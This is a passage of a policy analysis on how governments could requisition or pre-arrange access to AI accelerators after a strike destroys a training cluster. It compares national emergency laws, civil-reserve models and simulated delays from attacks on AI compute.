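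China's drone industry is a reason to doubt that this system works as well as the law implies. The country makes about 70 percent of the world's drones, but researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the industry could meet only 60 percent of wartime needs. In an article cited by Domino Theory, a Beijing defense think tank attributes the shortfall mainly to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian companies. Accelerators should be easier to mobilize in one respect, since the state would not need factories to make more of them.

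China may also have had more idle chips than the United States. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many data centers backed by local governments were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Some of that spare capacity is probably in use now, and many of those sites were small or had older chips.

### Britain, France and the European Union

In Britain, the monarch can make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including requisition property "with or without compensation". The minister must be satisfied that the need is urgent, that existing law is not enough and that the measures are proportionate. A missile strike would easily qualify as an emergency, but an unexplained failure at a data center might not, even if ministers suspected sabotage.

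British emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days. Ministers can make new ones, so a six-month takeover would need about six consecutive sets. Ministers have been reluctant to use these powers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government asked Parliament for a new act instead.

Britain has moved much faster in war, using the Crown's older prerogative powers. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on April 2, 1982, and the British government issued an order to requisition ships two days later. The liner *Canberra* returned to Southampton from a cruise on April 7 and sailed for the South Atlantic on April 9, carrying troops and fitted with new helicopter decks. Nobody has tested whether the same power covers accelerators, but a court might accept that in a comparable war.

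France has the broadest power of the three European systems in the table. Since 2023, the cabinet has been able to requisition any person, goods or services needed to counter a serious threat, and the prime minister can do so alone in an urgent defense case. Officials could order a company to hand over its servers or to keep running them for someone else. The owner could ask France's highest administrative court for an emergency ruling, which should come within 48 hours. By comparison, an American court could block an order for two to four weeks.

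The French government would also pay less than the American government, because it owes compensation only for direct, material and certain losses, not for the owner's lost profit. Six months of depreciation on a site with 250,000 H100e and a capital cost of $8.25 billion comes to about $0.8 billion, assuming a five-year life. Electricity and staff would be extra. The estimate of fair rent for the same site under American law was $1.4 billion to $5.3 billion.

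The European Union's powers would be of little help. In a declared chip crisis, the European Commission can require certain factories, mostly ones that received special status or public support, to fill particular orders first. This might speed up the supply of new chips, but it does not cover those already in a data center. Under the 2024 emergency act, the Commission can ask companies to prioritize crisis goods, but a company can decline if it explains why. These requests also exclude services, so the Commission could not use them to obtain computing time. Each national government would have to decide whether to redirect the chips in its own territory.

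### An American data center in the Gulf

Suppose an American cloud company has 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Abu Dhabi, serving Emirati businesses and government offices. This is the number the US Commerce Department approved for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025, and it equals 87,500 H100e, or almost 9 percent of the reference case. After an attack in the United States destroys an American lab's training cluster, the US government wants the chips for that lab.

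The operator has to obey both governments. The United States has authority over the company because it is American, and US export rules still apply to the chips abroad. The Emirates has authority over the building, the people who work in it and the contracts with local customers. It is uncertain whether a Defense Production Act order would cover equipment abroad, since American courts assume that a statute applies only at home unless Congress indicates otherwise. Government lawyers would probably write the order to require computing time from the parent company, without mentioning Abu Dhabi, and let the company choose where to supply it.

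Contracts would not resolve the conflict. Amazon's standard customer agreement excuses delays caused by "acts or orders of government" but does not specify which government. An Emirati customer that lost its capacity could argue in a local court that an American order does not excuse Amazon, and the court would not have to recognize the DPA's protection from damages.

The published terms of the 2025 agreement between the two governments deal mainly with investment, security and keeping the chips away from unauthorized users. They do not settle which government gets the capacity if both want it in an emergency. Brookings warns that host countries could gain leverage over American decisions in a crisis, and that the dependence would be costly for companies to undo.

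Remote use would be much easier to order than shipment, because only data would have to cross a border. The company could assign the servers to the lab from its American headquarters, and the lab could send its checkpoint over existing fiber. The Emirates could still stop the work by cutting the site's power or its connection. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, so they could presumably order a cutoff too. But that would be an open break with Washington and would shut down any local services still running at the site.

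The company would need Emirati cooperation at almost every step of shipping the chips home. The chips fill 486 racks that weigh about 730 tonnes with coolant, enough to load around eight large cargo planes. Local crews would have to disconnect the racks, customs officers clear them, and an airport accept the flights. A single official could delay the shipment by asking for more paperwork. Once in the United States, the racks would still need a suitable building.

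A lab might not want to train its best model in Abu Dhabi, because the site is within range of Iranian drones and a thief could copy the model there. It could instead use the Gulf chips to serve customers now served from American data centers, and add the freed American chips to the training run. Users might notice slightly slower replies.

### An American data center in Europe

In the second case, an American company has 50,000 H100s near Paris, and the French government wants them for a French lab that has lost its own cluster. A requisition decree covers property in France regardless of who owns it, so the company's French subsidiary would have to comply. A 1959 treaty between the two countries does not prohibit France from expropriating an American company's property, but requires France to pay just compensation.

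The French government might find the chips hard to use without the owner's help. Cloud companies often manage their sites with software and passwords controlled from abroad, and the US government could order the parent company to withdraw its support. With Nvidia servers, French engineers could erase the disks and install their own software, as they would at any unfamiliar site, which could take about two months. With Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, they would depend heavily on the maker for software, parts and advice, and might get very little use from the hardware.

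France would therefore do better to requisition the service, ordering the subsidiary to supply computing time to the French lab while leaving the company's staff in charge. This works best if the parent company cooperates or if the local staff can run the site without the parent's help. Amazon designed its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, to keep operating if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. A host government could probably take over such a site more easily than an ordinary one.

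If the U.S. government wanted the same 50,000 chips, the French government would have the advantage at the site, since its police could enter the building. The U.S. government could fine the parent company or delay France's next purchase of chips. The company's best option would be to let France use the Paris site and fill the American order from a data center in the United States, where it probably has many more chips. That would be harder if the attack on the United States had left every data center there full.

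Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia are in a weaker position than either owner. Beijing could order ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to give its rented capacity in Malaysia to a national project. But if an American cloud company owned the chips, Washington could order it to end the lease, and ByteDance would lose access within minutes. Beijing might also be able to requisition accelerators that foreign companies keep in China. Yang Tai-yuan, a security consultant in Taiwan, told Radio Taiwan International that the new mobilization law could apply to any company operating there, whoever owns it.

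### Strong powers over few chips

In most countries, these powers would replace little of a loss as large as the reference case. The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and no single government controls it. They also found that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to have less computing power than Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana. Even if European governments requisitioned all of those sites, they would get less than 1 million H100e. Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known sites in operation.

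China has the broadest legal powers of any country with a large fleet, but US export controls have limited the number and quality of its chips. Fast requisition could replace a cluster the size of Zhangbei, but probably not one as large as the reference case.

Requisition is more useful to a small state when the loss is small. Isambard-AI, the British government's supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. If an attack destroyed it, ministers could probably find a replacement in one commercial data center, and the owner might agree to rent it out sooner than ministers could write the regulations to requisition it.

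A host country with few chips of its own can also gain influence by refusing access to foreign-owned chips on its territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the power of oil exporters, and argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing could give a country real leverage if it could credibly take that computing offline. The United Arab Emirates could delay an American lab that was counting on chips in Abu Dhabi, though it could not rebuild an American training cluster. Refusing access would make cloud companies slower to build there again.

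## Access agreed before a crisis

If a government starts looking for accelerators only after an attack, the lab that lost its cluster must wait while officials find the chips, write the orders and perhaps defend them in court. The government could do most of this work in peacetime by paying owners to promise to hand over capacity on set terms. The US military has had such an arrangement with airlines since the 1950s. In 2026, several people proposed something similar for computing, although none of them was addressing the destruction of a commercial training cluster.

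### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) dates from 1951, shortly after civilian planes helped supply West Berlin during the Soviet blockade. Its legal basis is the allocation power in Title I of the DPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021). Airlines sign contracts that pledge aircraft and crews for emergencies, and in return they get preference for the military's ordinary business. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024) reports that CRAF airlines carry more than 90 percent of the military's passengers and 40 percent of its cargo day to day.

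To join the international part of the fleet in 2021, an airline had to commit 40 percent of its suitable aircraft and keep four full crews for each one. General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, told the Senate in March 2026 that the program had grown to 29 airlines, the most on record, and that activating it would add 253 aircraft to the military's long-range airlift (Reed (2026)).

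Reed's command can activate the fleet in three stages if the defense secretary approves. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* describes Stage I as suitable for small regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war and Stage III for national mobilization. Airlines must have aircraft and crews ready within 24 to 72 hours of being assigned a mission, depending on the stage. They keep operating their own planes and can refuse missions they consider too dangerous.

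The military has activated the fleet only three times. The first activation, for the Gulf War, lasted from August 1990 to May 1991. By the Air Force Historical Foundation's count, the airlines flew 5,460 missions, carrying 726,000 passengers and 230,000 tons of cargo, for $1.4 billion. The second was for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The third, in August 2021, used 18 aircraft from six airlines to carry people who had already left Kabul on military flights.

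Officials usually ask for volunteers first. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they gave the airlines classified briefings and asked who could help. Five companies agreed, and by 2024 five or six of their freighters were landing in Poland on a typical day. The command also used volunteers instead of activation for military aid to Israel. The threat of activation probably makes volunteering more attractive, but the program's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that overusing it would lose the airlines' trust.

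### From aircraft to accelerators

Some features of the air fleet would suit computing. Cloud companies could keep running their own sites, as airlines keep flying their own planes, so the government would not need to find thousands of technicians. The share requested would also be similar. The 2021 activation took 4 percent of the 450 aircraft then in the program, and replacing the cluster in the reference case would take about 3.5 percent of the accelerators in the United States. If cloud companies also pledged 40 percent of their suitable chips, they would need a total of 2.5 million H100e at sites fit for large training runs.

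The main difference is how long the user needs the equipment. An aircraft is free again after a mission of a few hours or days, and the airline can send a different one next time, but a training run needs the same well-connected chips for months. A lab could move to a new site every 30 days to spread the burden, but preparing each site would take about 13 days, even if the lab knew it well. To avoid interrupting the run, the lab would have to hold both sites while it prepared the new one, which would add about 43 percent to the computing time it took from other users.

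The Gulf War also exposed a problem with activating capacity in large blocks. A study for the Pentagon by the consulting firm LMI found that the military did not always need all the capability in a stage, and that airlines were left with activated planes that were only partly used. Air Mobility Command has since guaranteed activated aircraft at least 12 hours of use a day. A computing reserve would do better to call up named sites, because the lab needs particular networks, not a percentage of everyone's chips.

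Peacetime business would be a weaker incentive for cloud companies than for airlines. The Pentagon's main cloud contract has a ceiling of $9 billion over several years, and the department plans to open its successor to companies beyond the four largest providers (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*). Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9 billion in a little over seven months under their lease. CNAS (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, and that AI companies want more computing power than their suppliers can deliver. A company that can sell every chip-hour at a good price has little reason to accept interruptions for a share of $9 billion. A smaller cloud company might accept them, especially if the contract helped it borrow money.

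### The COVID-19 supercomputing consortium

The nearest precedent in computing is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House, the Department of Energy and IBM organized in 2020 to give researchers free access to large computers. The National Science Foundation dates the first discussions to March 11 and 12 and the launch to March 22. The first research proposal arrived two days later. The members accepted a short statement of intent instead of signing formal legal agreements.

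The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium started with 16 supercomputers and some cloud capacity, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* (2020). It grew to more than 40 members and counted 49,800 GPUs among their machines. If these were mostly similar to Nvidia's V100, a common supercomputer chip at the time with about 6 percent of an H100's peak speed, the pool equaled only about 3,000 H100e. The members matched more than 100 separate projects, including studies of the virus's structure and possible drugs, to suitable systems, and never joined their machines for a single job.

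The agreement came together in 11 days, but the consortium did not reach 50 active projects until May 15, almost eight weeks after its launch. Reviewing proposals, matching them to machines and helping new users start took a lot of staff time, even though the consortium had the advantage of using the National Science Foundation's existing system for handling requests.

The consortium's informality also limited what it could do. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) says that the lack of formal agreements confined the consortium to open research that scientists could publish. Companies working on treatments could not easily bring secret data. Diverting machines also delayed other research, and the report raises concerns about the effect on long-term competitiveness. An AI lab restoring its most valuable model would need the confidentiality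 that the consortium lacked, and its hosts would be giving up paid work for months.

### The government's reserve on paper

The council's report proposed a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve, and compared it to CRAF and the merchant marine. Government laboratories, universities and companies would sign agreements before a crisis. A program office would draw up the criteria for activating the reserve, match users to machines and run at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would have to approve activation. The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year, and the software to connect the members another $2 million.

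The machines are the expensive part. The council thought an agency would need about 20 percent more capacity than it normally used, and proposed that the government pay for the addition. The owner would use the extra machines for its own work in ordinary times, but in an emergency it would have to give up much more of its system than those machines. At that ratio, a company would need 5 million H100e of ordinary capacity to have 1 million extra.

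The extra million chips would cost about $33 billion at the price of Meta's newest large site, or $6.6 billion a year over a five-year life, before electricity. But because the chips would earn money in peacetime, the government might have to pay only a fraction of this for the right to interrupt their normal use.

A pilot office now exists. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists no companies among the office's members, which include the Defense Department, the Army, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The office's published activities are a workshop in March 2025 and a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis.

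*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes an exercise held on August 21, 2024, with 20 experts, mostly from federal agencies. They discussed a large leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier, first one week and then six months afterward. For each, they listed the machines and data they could offer, the likely users, ways to choose between requests, and the legal powers they would need.

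The experts disagreed about how serious a disaster should be to activate the reserve, and whether the reserve should help with immediate tasks such as planning evacuations or only with research. Cohen and Patel's most useful finding for redirection is that agencies could solve the technical problems of sharing machines fairly quickly, but getting the legal authority to share them could take months and might require an act of Congress, even during a crisis. Private owners can rent out their chips without new legislation, but the exercise included no companies, so it provides no evidence about what a cloud provider would accept.

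### Proposals from 2026

The newer proposals mainly address the military's shortage of computing power for classified work. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026) that the armed forces might suddenly need to retrain AI models during a war, which can take thousands of GPUs. Carroll thinks filling classified data centers with spare chips would waste money and drive up prices. Carroll would instead let the military use commercial GPUs under emergency conditions set in advance, with software controls to keep the work secret, and suggests contracts modeled on CRAF.

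Andreas Theodoropoulos of the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, made a similar proposal in August for a "Strategic Compute Reserve". The Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centers and certify their security in peacetime, so that it could switch them to classified work in a war. Theodoropoulos cites, among other evidence, the surge in the military's use of the Maven targeting system during the war with Iran. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that classified use rose 89 percent in a month and that the system processed about 20 billion tokens on its busiest day.

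Processing 20 billion tokens a day takes relatively little computing. If the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, it would require an average of about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. About 230 H100e could supply that at a tenth of their peak speed. Allowing for bursts of demand and spare machines might raise the number to a few thousand. Theodoropoulos expects a war with China to require far more computing than the Pentagon now plans for, but a reserve sized for this kind of work could still be hundreds of times too small for the reference case.

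In a May letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI instead asked for the government to have its own "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centers, power and operators for running the most advanced models (Lehane, 2026). Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil. The comparison is weak in one respect, because oil keeps well underground while stored accelerators soon become outdated. Lehane partly allows for this by asking for capacity that the government can refresh.

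| Proposal | What it would secure | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2021 | Shared use of government, university and company machines | Research during disasters |
| Carroll, April 2026 | Emergency use of commercial GPUs | Classified military work, including retraining models |
| Lehane, May 2026 | Dedicated capacity under government control | Running advanced models for federal agencies |
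| Special Competitive Studies Project, August 2026 | Emergency use of data centers certified in advance | Classified military work |

Some advocates of a reserve would profit from it. OpenAI sells models to the government, which can only buy more of them if it has somewhere to run them. Cloud companies would earn fees from a reserve even if nobody ever activated it. The idea still deserves consideration, since airlines profit from the Civil Reserve Air Fleet too, but the government should get its estimates of the capacity it needs from someone else.

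The government would have to change the plans before it could use them to restore a commercial training cluster. The user would be a private lab, so Congress would have to accept public money going to one company, or the lab would have to pay. The loss of a cluster would have to count as an emergency even if the country was not at war. The reserve would also need a million H100e in a few large, well-networked blocks, with the right to keep them for months. OpenAI's plan would need the biggest change, because government-owned chips for running models would help a lab that had lost its cluster only if the government built them into a training cluster and lent it out.

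### Guarding the work at someone else's site

The military does its classified computing in dedicated, government-controlled facilities staffed only by US citizens. Commercial sites may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. Carroll points out that Google Cloud already protects sensitive but unclassified government data mainly with software, and wants research on extending this method to classified work. Carroll concedes that software controls are not foolproof, but thinks the risk may be worth taking if it lets the military retrain a model in days instead of weeks.

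A commercial lab's model is usually not classified, so the lab could move to another company's site without meeting these rules. The danger of theft would be similar, however, because the lab would be putting its most valuable model in a building run by another company, possibly a competitor. Some recent Nvidia GPUs can encrypt data on its way into the chip and stop the host computer from reading the chip's memory, but it is harder to protect the traffic between thousands of servers this way without slowing the run.

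The lab and the host could settle much of this in peacetime. They could agree on which staff may enter the halls and vet those people, and the host could give the lab a trusted copy of the servers' firmware. Physical protection takes longer to improve. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centers are becoming more valuable targets for physical attacks, and calls for a federal security framework.

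Companies may not pay for better security on their own. The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* argues that a company that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind its competitors. The paper proposes that the government offer help with energy and permits in return for strong security. The same offer could attract members to a reserve, since a faster power connection may be worth more to a cloud company than business from the military.

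A reserve also gives an enemy a list of targets. In comments on the government's 2021 plan, the computer maker HPE warned that the emergency itself might disable some of the reserve. If the government signed up six sites of 250,000 H100e each, it could lose two of them along with the main cluster and still have a million H100e. Keeping the list of sites secret would help a little, but satellites can see large data centers, and hundreds of employees would know about the rehearsals.

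### Agreements between competitors

One company can promise capacity to the government without raising an antitrust problem. The problem arises if several cloud companies meet to decide who gives up chips, which customers lose service and what everyone charges, because in ordinary times that could look like a cartel.

Section 708 of the DPA offers a way around this through "voluntary agreements". The president or a delegated official must first find that conditions may threaten the national defense or preparations for it. Companies and a government sponsor then write the agreement, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it. Companies that follow its terms have a defense against antitrust suits, unless they used the agreement as a cover for breaking antitrust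 laws. In an emergency, they also have a defense against customers who sue for breach of contract, if carrying out the agreement was the main cause of the breach.

The military already relies on this power for shipping. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, shipping companies commit vessels and other transport for use in war. Reed says it would provide over 95 percent of the ocean capacity for dry cargo needed to keep forces supplied. The agreement is a closer model for a training run than CRAF, because a ship can be away for weeks or months.

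Such an agreement takes time to set up. President Trump declared an emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, but the government's voluntary agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies took effect only in August. A five-month delay after an attack would remove most of the benefit of redirection. Because Section 708 does not expire with the DPA's compulsory powers, officials could start work on an agreement now.

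AI companies could also insure one another through a voluntary agreement. Suppose five of them each pledged 250,000 H100e. If one lost its largest cluster, the other four would lend it a total of 1 million H100e. For a lab with 5.5 million H100e, the pledge would be less than 5 percent of its computing power. Each lender would be helping a rival, but it could claim the same help if it lost its own largest cluster. Labs that rent their chips would need the chips' owners to join as well. The chips lent by the four companies would probably be at different sites.

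### What a reserve contract should say

**Notice.** The provider can clear the site gradually, because engineers test a new cluster in stages. A contract could require 10,000 chips within 24 hours and the rest over the next several days without delaying the lab much. The contract should also state how long the lab may keep the chips. Six months, with a possible extension at a higher price, would cover the 100 days left in the earlier example of an interrupted run, even if the replacement cluster ran at little more than half the speed of the original.

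An inference site may lack the network that training needs, so the contract should specify the bandwidth per chip (50 gigabytes a second would match the H100 example), the number of chips that can use it at once, and the capacity of the links to other reserve sites. Similarly, CRAF freighters need strong floors and tie-downs for military pallets, and many passenger planes converted to carry parcels don't have them. The best way to check the network is to run a real training program and measure its speed. CRAF inspectors likewise examine an airline's planes and crews before it can receive a contract.

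**Rehearsals.** A yearly test should use the whole site, because many faults appear only at full scale. Taking 250,000 H100e for two days would cost between $16 million and $58 million at the rental prices used earlier. That is expensive for a drill, but it could bring the time needed to prepare an unfamiliar site down from 60 days to closer to 13. The lab could run its current model during the test and keep the results, so some of the money would go toward useful work.

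**Price.** The government or the lab would pay a small yearly fee, and the full rent after activation. If customers accepted the risk of interruption for a 5 percent discount, the yearly fee for a million H100e would be between $0.6 billion and $2.1 billion at the same rental prices. Nobody knows what discount they would want, but it could be several times higher and still cost less than leaving the same chips idle. The contract should tie the rent to recent market prices. If it fixed the rent years in advance and an attack then raised prices, a provider might prefer to break the contract and pay damages.

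**Displaced customers.** The provider should decide in peacetime which customers would lose service first and put an interruption clause in their contracts. Many customers already accept similar terms when they rent spot servers, which are cheaper because the provider can reclaim them. A hospital or a military contractor could pay full price for capacity outside the reserve and keep its service. The government should also activate the reserve through a formal Defense Production Act order, which would protect the provider from damages if a displaced customer sued.

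## How much of the delay from a strike redirection removes

In the reference case, advance agreements and emergency orders might let an interrupted training run resume in one to three months, instead of waiting more than 15 months for a new cluster. After a much larger attack, on half or more of a country's accelerators, redirection could also recover most of the lost time, but only if one lab got nearly all the surviving accelerators.

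### A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese computing

A simulation published in 2026 estimates how far attacks on AI hardware would set back the United States and China. It measures progress in effective compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles on the same chips. The simulation sets one target for AI that outperforms human AI researchers and another for superintelligence. The delay is how much later a country reaches a target after an attack than it would have in peace.

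The estimate uses a forecast of growth in the world's computing power, Epoch AI's data on clusters, and a model of how computing power speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's computing power. Its share falls to 9 percent by the date of the attack, assuming the United States partly cuts off China's access to chips through imports, smuggling and remote rental.

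| Attack | What it destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centers | 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing computing | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | The leading chip factories and packaging plants | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but little effect late in development |
| Medium | Both of the above | A similar peak, and the attack stays effective for longer |
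| Maximal | 90 percent of existing computing, then 90 percent of new computing every month | Much the longest delay |

Attacks on data centers alone achieve little because a country's computing power grows so fast. If it doubles every seven to nine months, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it without affecting the supply of new chips, the country regains its old total in roughly six and a half to eight months.

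The simulation study suggests thinking of strikes on computing as a delay of one to five years. In the main scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. In a harsher test, the leading lab lost 90 percent of its present and future computing and the attacker also hit the supply chain. An early attack of this kind delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, and one just before the end of development delayed it by about six months. Attacks on chip factories cause less delay late in development because the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs.

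The author then adds redirection. In the month of the attack, the government gives the leading lab 90 percent of the country's surviving computing power, and 90 percent of any built later. The lab uses all of this for experiments, training and AI research assistants. It stops serving customers, who used 37 percent of its computing power at the start of the simulation.

Redirecting existing chips nearly cancels the delay from the medium attack. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading lab can even end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could frighten Washington into concentrating American chips in one company.

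Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the leading lab has 20 percent of the country's accelerators, near the top of the range for OpenAI's share of the American fleet at the end of 2025, and uses 63 percent of them for research and development (R&D). Its R&D then uses 12.6 percent of national computing. The table shows the lab's R&D computing immediately after an attack that hits all owners equally, as a percentage of the country's total computing before the attack.

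| Share of national computing destroyed | Lab's R&D without redirection | Lab's R&D with redirection | Change from before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supply chain only) | 12.6% | 90% | 7.1 times as much |
| Half | 6.3% | 45% | 3.6 times as much |
| Nine-tenths | 1.3% | 9% | 0.7 times as much |

Much of this gain comes from concentrating the country's chips in one lab, which a government could do without being attacked first. The simulation compares a country that pools its chips after an attack with one that never pools them. If the defender was going to pool its chips anyway, an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of them would leave the lab with a tenth of what it would have had, and redirection would recover none of the loss.

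### What the simulation takes for granted

The simulated redirection is far larger than the reference case needs. After the loss of one cluster, about 28 million H100e would survive in the United States. The simulation redirects nine-tenths of that, or 25 million, leaving 3 million for everyone else in the country. Replacing the cluster takes only 1 million, so a government that got a tenth of the simulated amount would still have more than enough. A country that had lost 90 percent of its fleet, however, would have to succeed in redirecting chips almost everywhere.

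A transfer within a month is plausible for one well-prepared site, but not for thousands of sites with different owners. New chips are easier to redirect because nobody is using them yet, but the medium attack also destroys the factories that make them. Redirection would then depend mainly on chips already in use.

The simulation also leaves out any performance that redirected chips would lose to slow networks or differences in hardware. Most R&D computing probably goes to experiments rather than large training runs, which makes this omission less unrealistic.

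The legal assumption is much harder to defend. Nine-tenths of the country's chips would include most of those that firms such as Meta use for their own products, and the government has weaker legal powers over those chips.

The lab's staff and data might not survive intact either. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the arguments on both sides, lists frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers among the actions China might take. China might also plant malicious code in American training runs, or claim to have done so. A lab that no longer trusted its checkpoint would have to go back to an older one or start again, however many chips it received. Even if its staff were unharmed, a single lab might need months to find good uses for several times its old computing power.

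Two further assumptions favor the defender. The simulation assumes that construction of new data centers continues on schedule, although its author expects an attack to scare off investors and insurers. The redirection results also cover only one-time attacks, while a rival willing to strike again could attack the sites where the leading lab's new chips were running.

### Slower research and stopped runs

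A lab that loses some of its chips can usually continue its research at a slower pace. A related calculation estimates how much longer an AI company would take to get from one level of capability to another if its R&D computing fell by a factor of k and then stayed constant. The time grows by a factor of

N = k^a

where the exponent a depends mainly on how much algorithmic progress relies on experiments and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For a tenfold cut, the median estimate is that progress takes about six times as long, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. That makes a about 0.78.

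Progress slows tenfold at the moment of the cut. But the search for better algorithms slows by less, and each improvement makes the remaining computing more productive, so the pace partly recovers.

The lab in the earlier example has 5.5 million H100e and uses half of them for R&D. If the whole loss fell on R&D, its R&D compute would drop from 2.75 million to 1.75 million H100e, so k would be 1.57 and the same progress would take about 1.4 times as long. After a year without replacements, the lab would be about three and a half months behind where it would have been. If replacements arrived after two months, it would be about 18 days behind.

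A training run that needs the whole lost cluster stops, rather than slowing down, until the lab has somewhere to continue it. A two-month wait therefore delays the run by two full months.

### The cost of late or unusable chips

The next figures are an illustration and not a forecast, and they are separate from the strike simulation. They use the earlier example of a run with 100 days left and a checkpoint that survived elsewhere. Without redirection, the run waits 470 days for a new cluster, about as long as Colossus 2 took to build. With redirection, the delay in days is

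T + 100 × (1/u − 1)

where T is the number of days before the run resumes and u is the usable share of the lost capacity. The percentages show how much of the 470-day delay redirection removes.

| Time until the run resumes | All capacity usable | A quarter unusable | Half unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days (100%) | 33 days (93%) | 100 days (79%) |
| One month | 30 days (94%) | 63 days (87%) | 130 days (72%) |
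| Three months | 90 days (81%) | 123 days (74%) | 190 days (60%) |
| Six months | 180 days (62%) | 213 days (55%) | 280 days (40%) |

Even the worst case in the table removes two-fifths of the delay, because the wait for a new cluster is so long. Unusable capacity adds more delay when more of the run is left. Working at half capacity would add 100 days to a run with 100 days left but 300 days to a run with 300 days left, and in the longer run the lab would probably switch to the new cluster when it opened. A government can make up for unusable chips by redirecting additional chips that can join the same run, but it can make up for a late start only by finding a bigger cluster than the one it lost.

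Delaney counts Chinese attacks as successful if they delay American AI development by at least six months. By that standard, applied to this one run, the strike would fail if the lab resumed within a month at half its old capacity, or within three months at three-quarters of it. The strike would succeed if the lab took three months to resume and had only half its old capacity.

### The wait for a new cluster

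The 470-day wait may be too short for most sites. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that building the shell of a very large data center takes roughly 18 to 24 months, and delays in connecting to the grid can lengthen a project further. If the replacement took 24 months, redirection after three months at half capacity would remove 74 percent of the delay instead of 60 percent.

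The owner would have good commercial reasons to hurry in any case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, modeled data center finances and found that how soon a site gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. If the loss scales with capacity, the same delay would cost the 1.1-gigawatt reference case more than $5.5 billion.

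The chips for a replacement would be available much sooner than the building. If the American fleet of 29 million H100e is growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year, it gains between 2.2 and 2.9 million H100e a month. So about every two weeks, the country adds as much computing as the destroyed cluster had.

New chip deliveries are a serious alternative to chips already in use. Their buyers have usually reserved space and power for them, so officials might have to redirect a nearly finished data center along with its hardware.

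Redirecting existing accelerators would be worth much less if a half-built site and new chips cut the wait for a new cluster to six months. If the run resumed at half capacity after three months and moved to the new cluster when it opened, the delay would fall only from 180 days to 135. If it resumed at full capacity after one month, the delay would fall to 30 days. A state with a site close to completion should redirect existing chips only if it can do so quickly.

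### Whether surviving fleets weaken deterrence

The prospect of quick recovery weakens the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where each side can be almost certain that retaliation would succeed. They argue that a strike on a data center offers no such certainty because the defender can rebuild it or move the training to other facilities.

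*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion because an attacker might not be able to hit enough of the hardware. The chips may be of different makes and belong to different organizations, and operators could stop a spreading cyberattack by switching off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games the paper describes, regular sabotage between the United States and China slowed their AI projects but never stopped them.

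The variety of chips and owners limits what a single cyberattack can reach, but it also makes the surviving chips harder to combine. A country with five identical, well-connected clusters could redirect them more easily, but it might lose all five to the same software flaw.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that strikes on clusters would not stop advances in algorithms, which don't depend on having a big cluster in a particular place. It also argues that as algorithms, hardware and distributed training improve, developers will eventually no longer need big data centers to advance the frontier. That may turn out to be right, but the published training runs across distant sites are still far smaller than the reference case.

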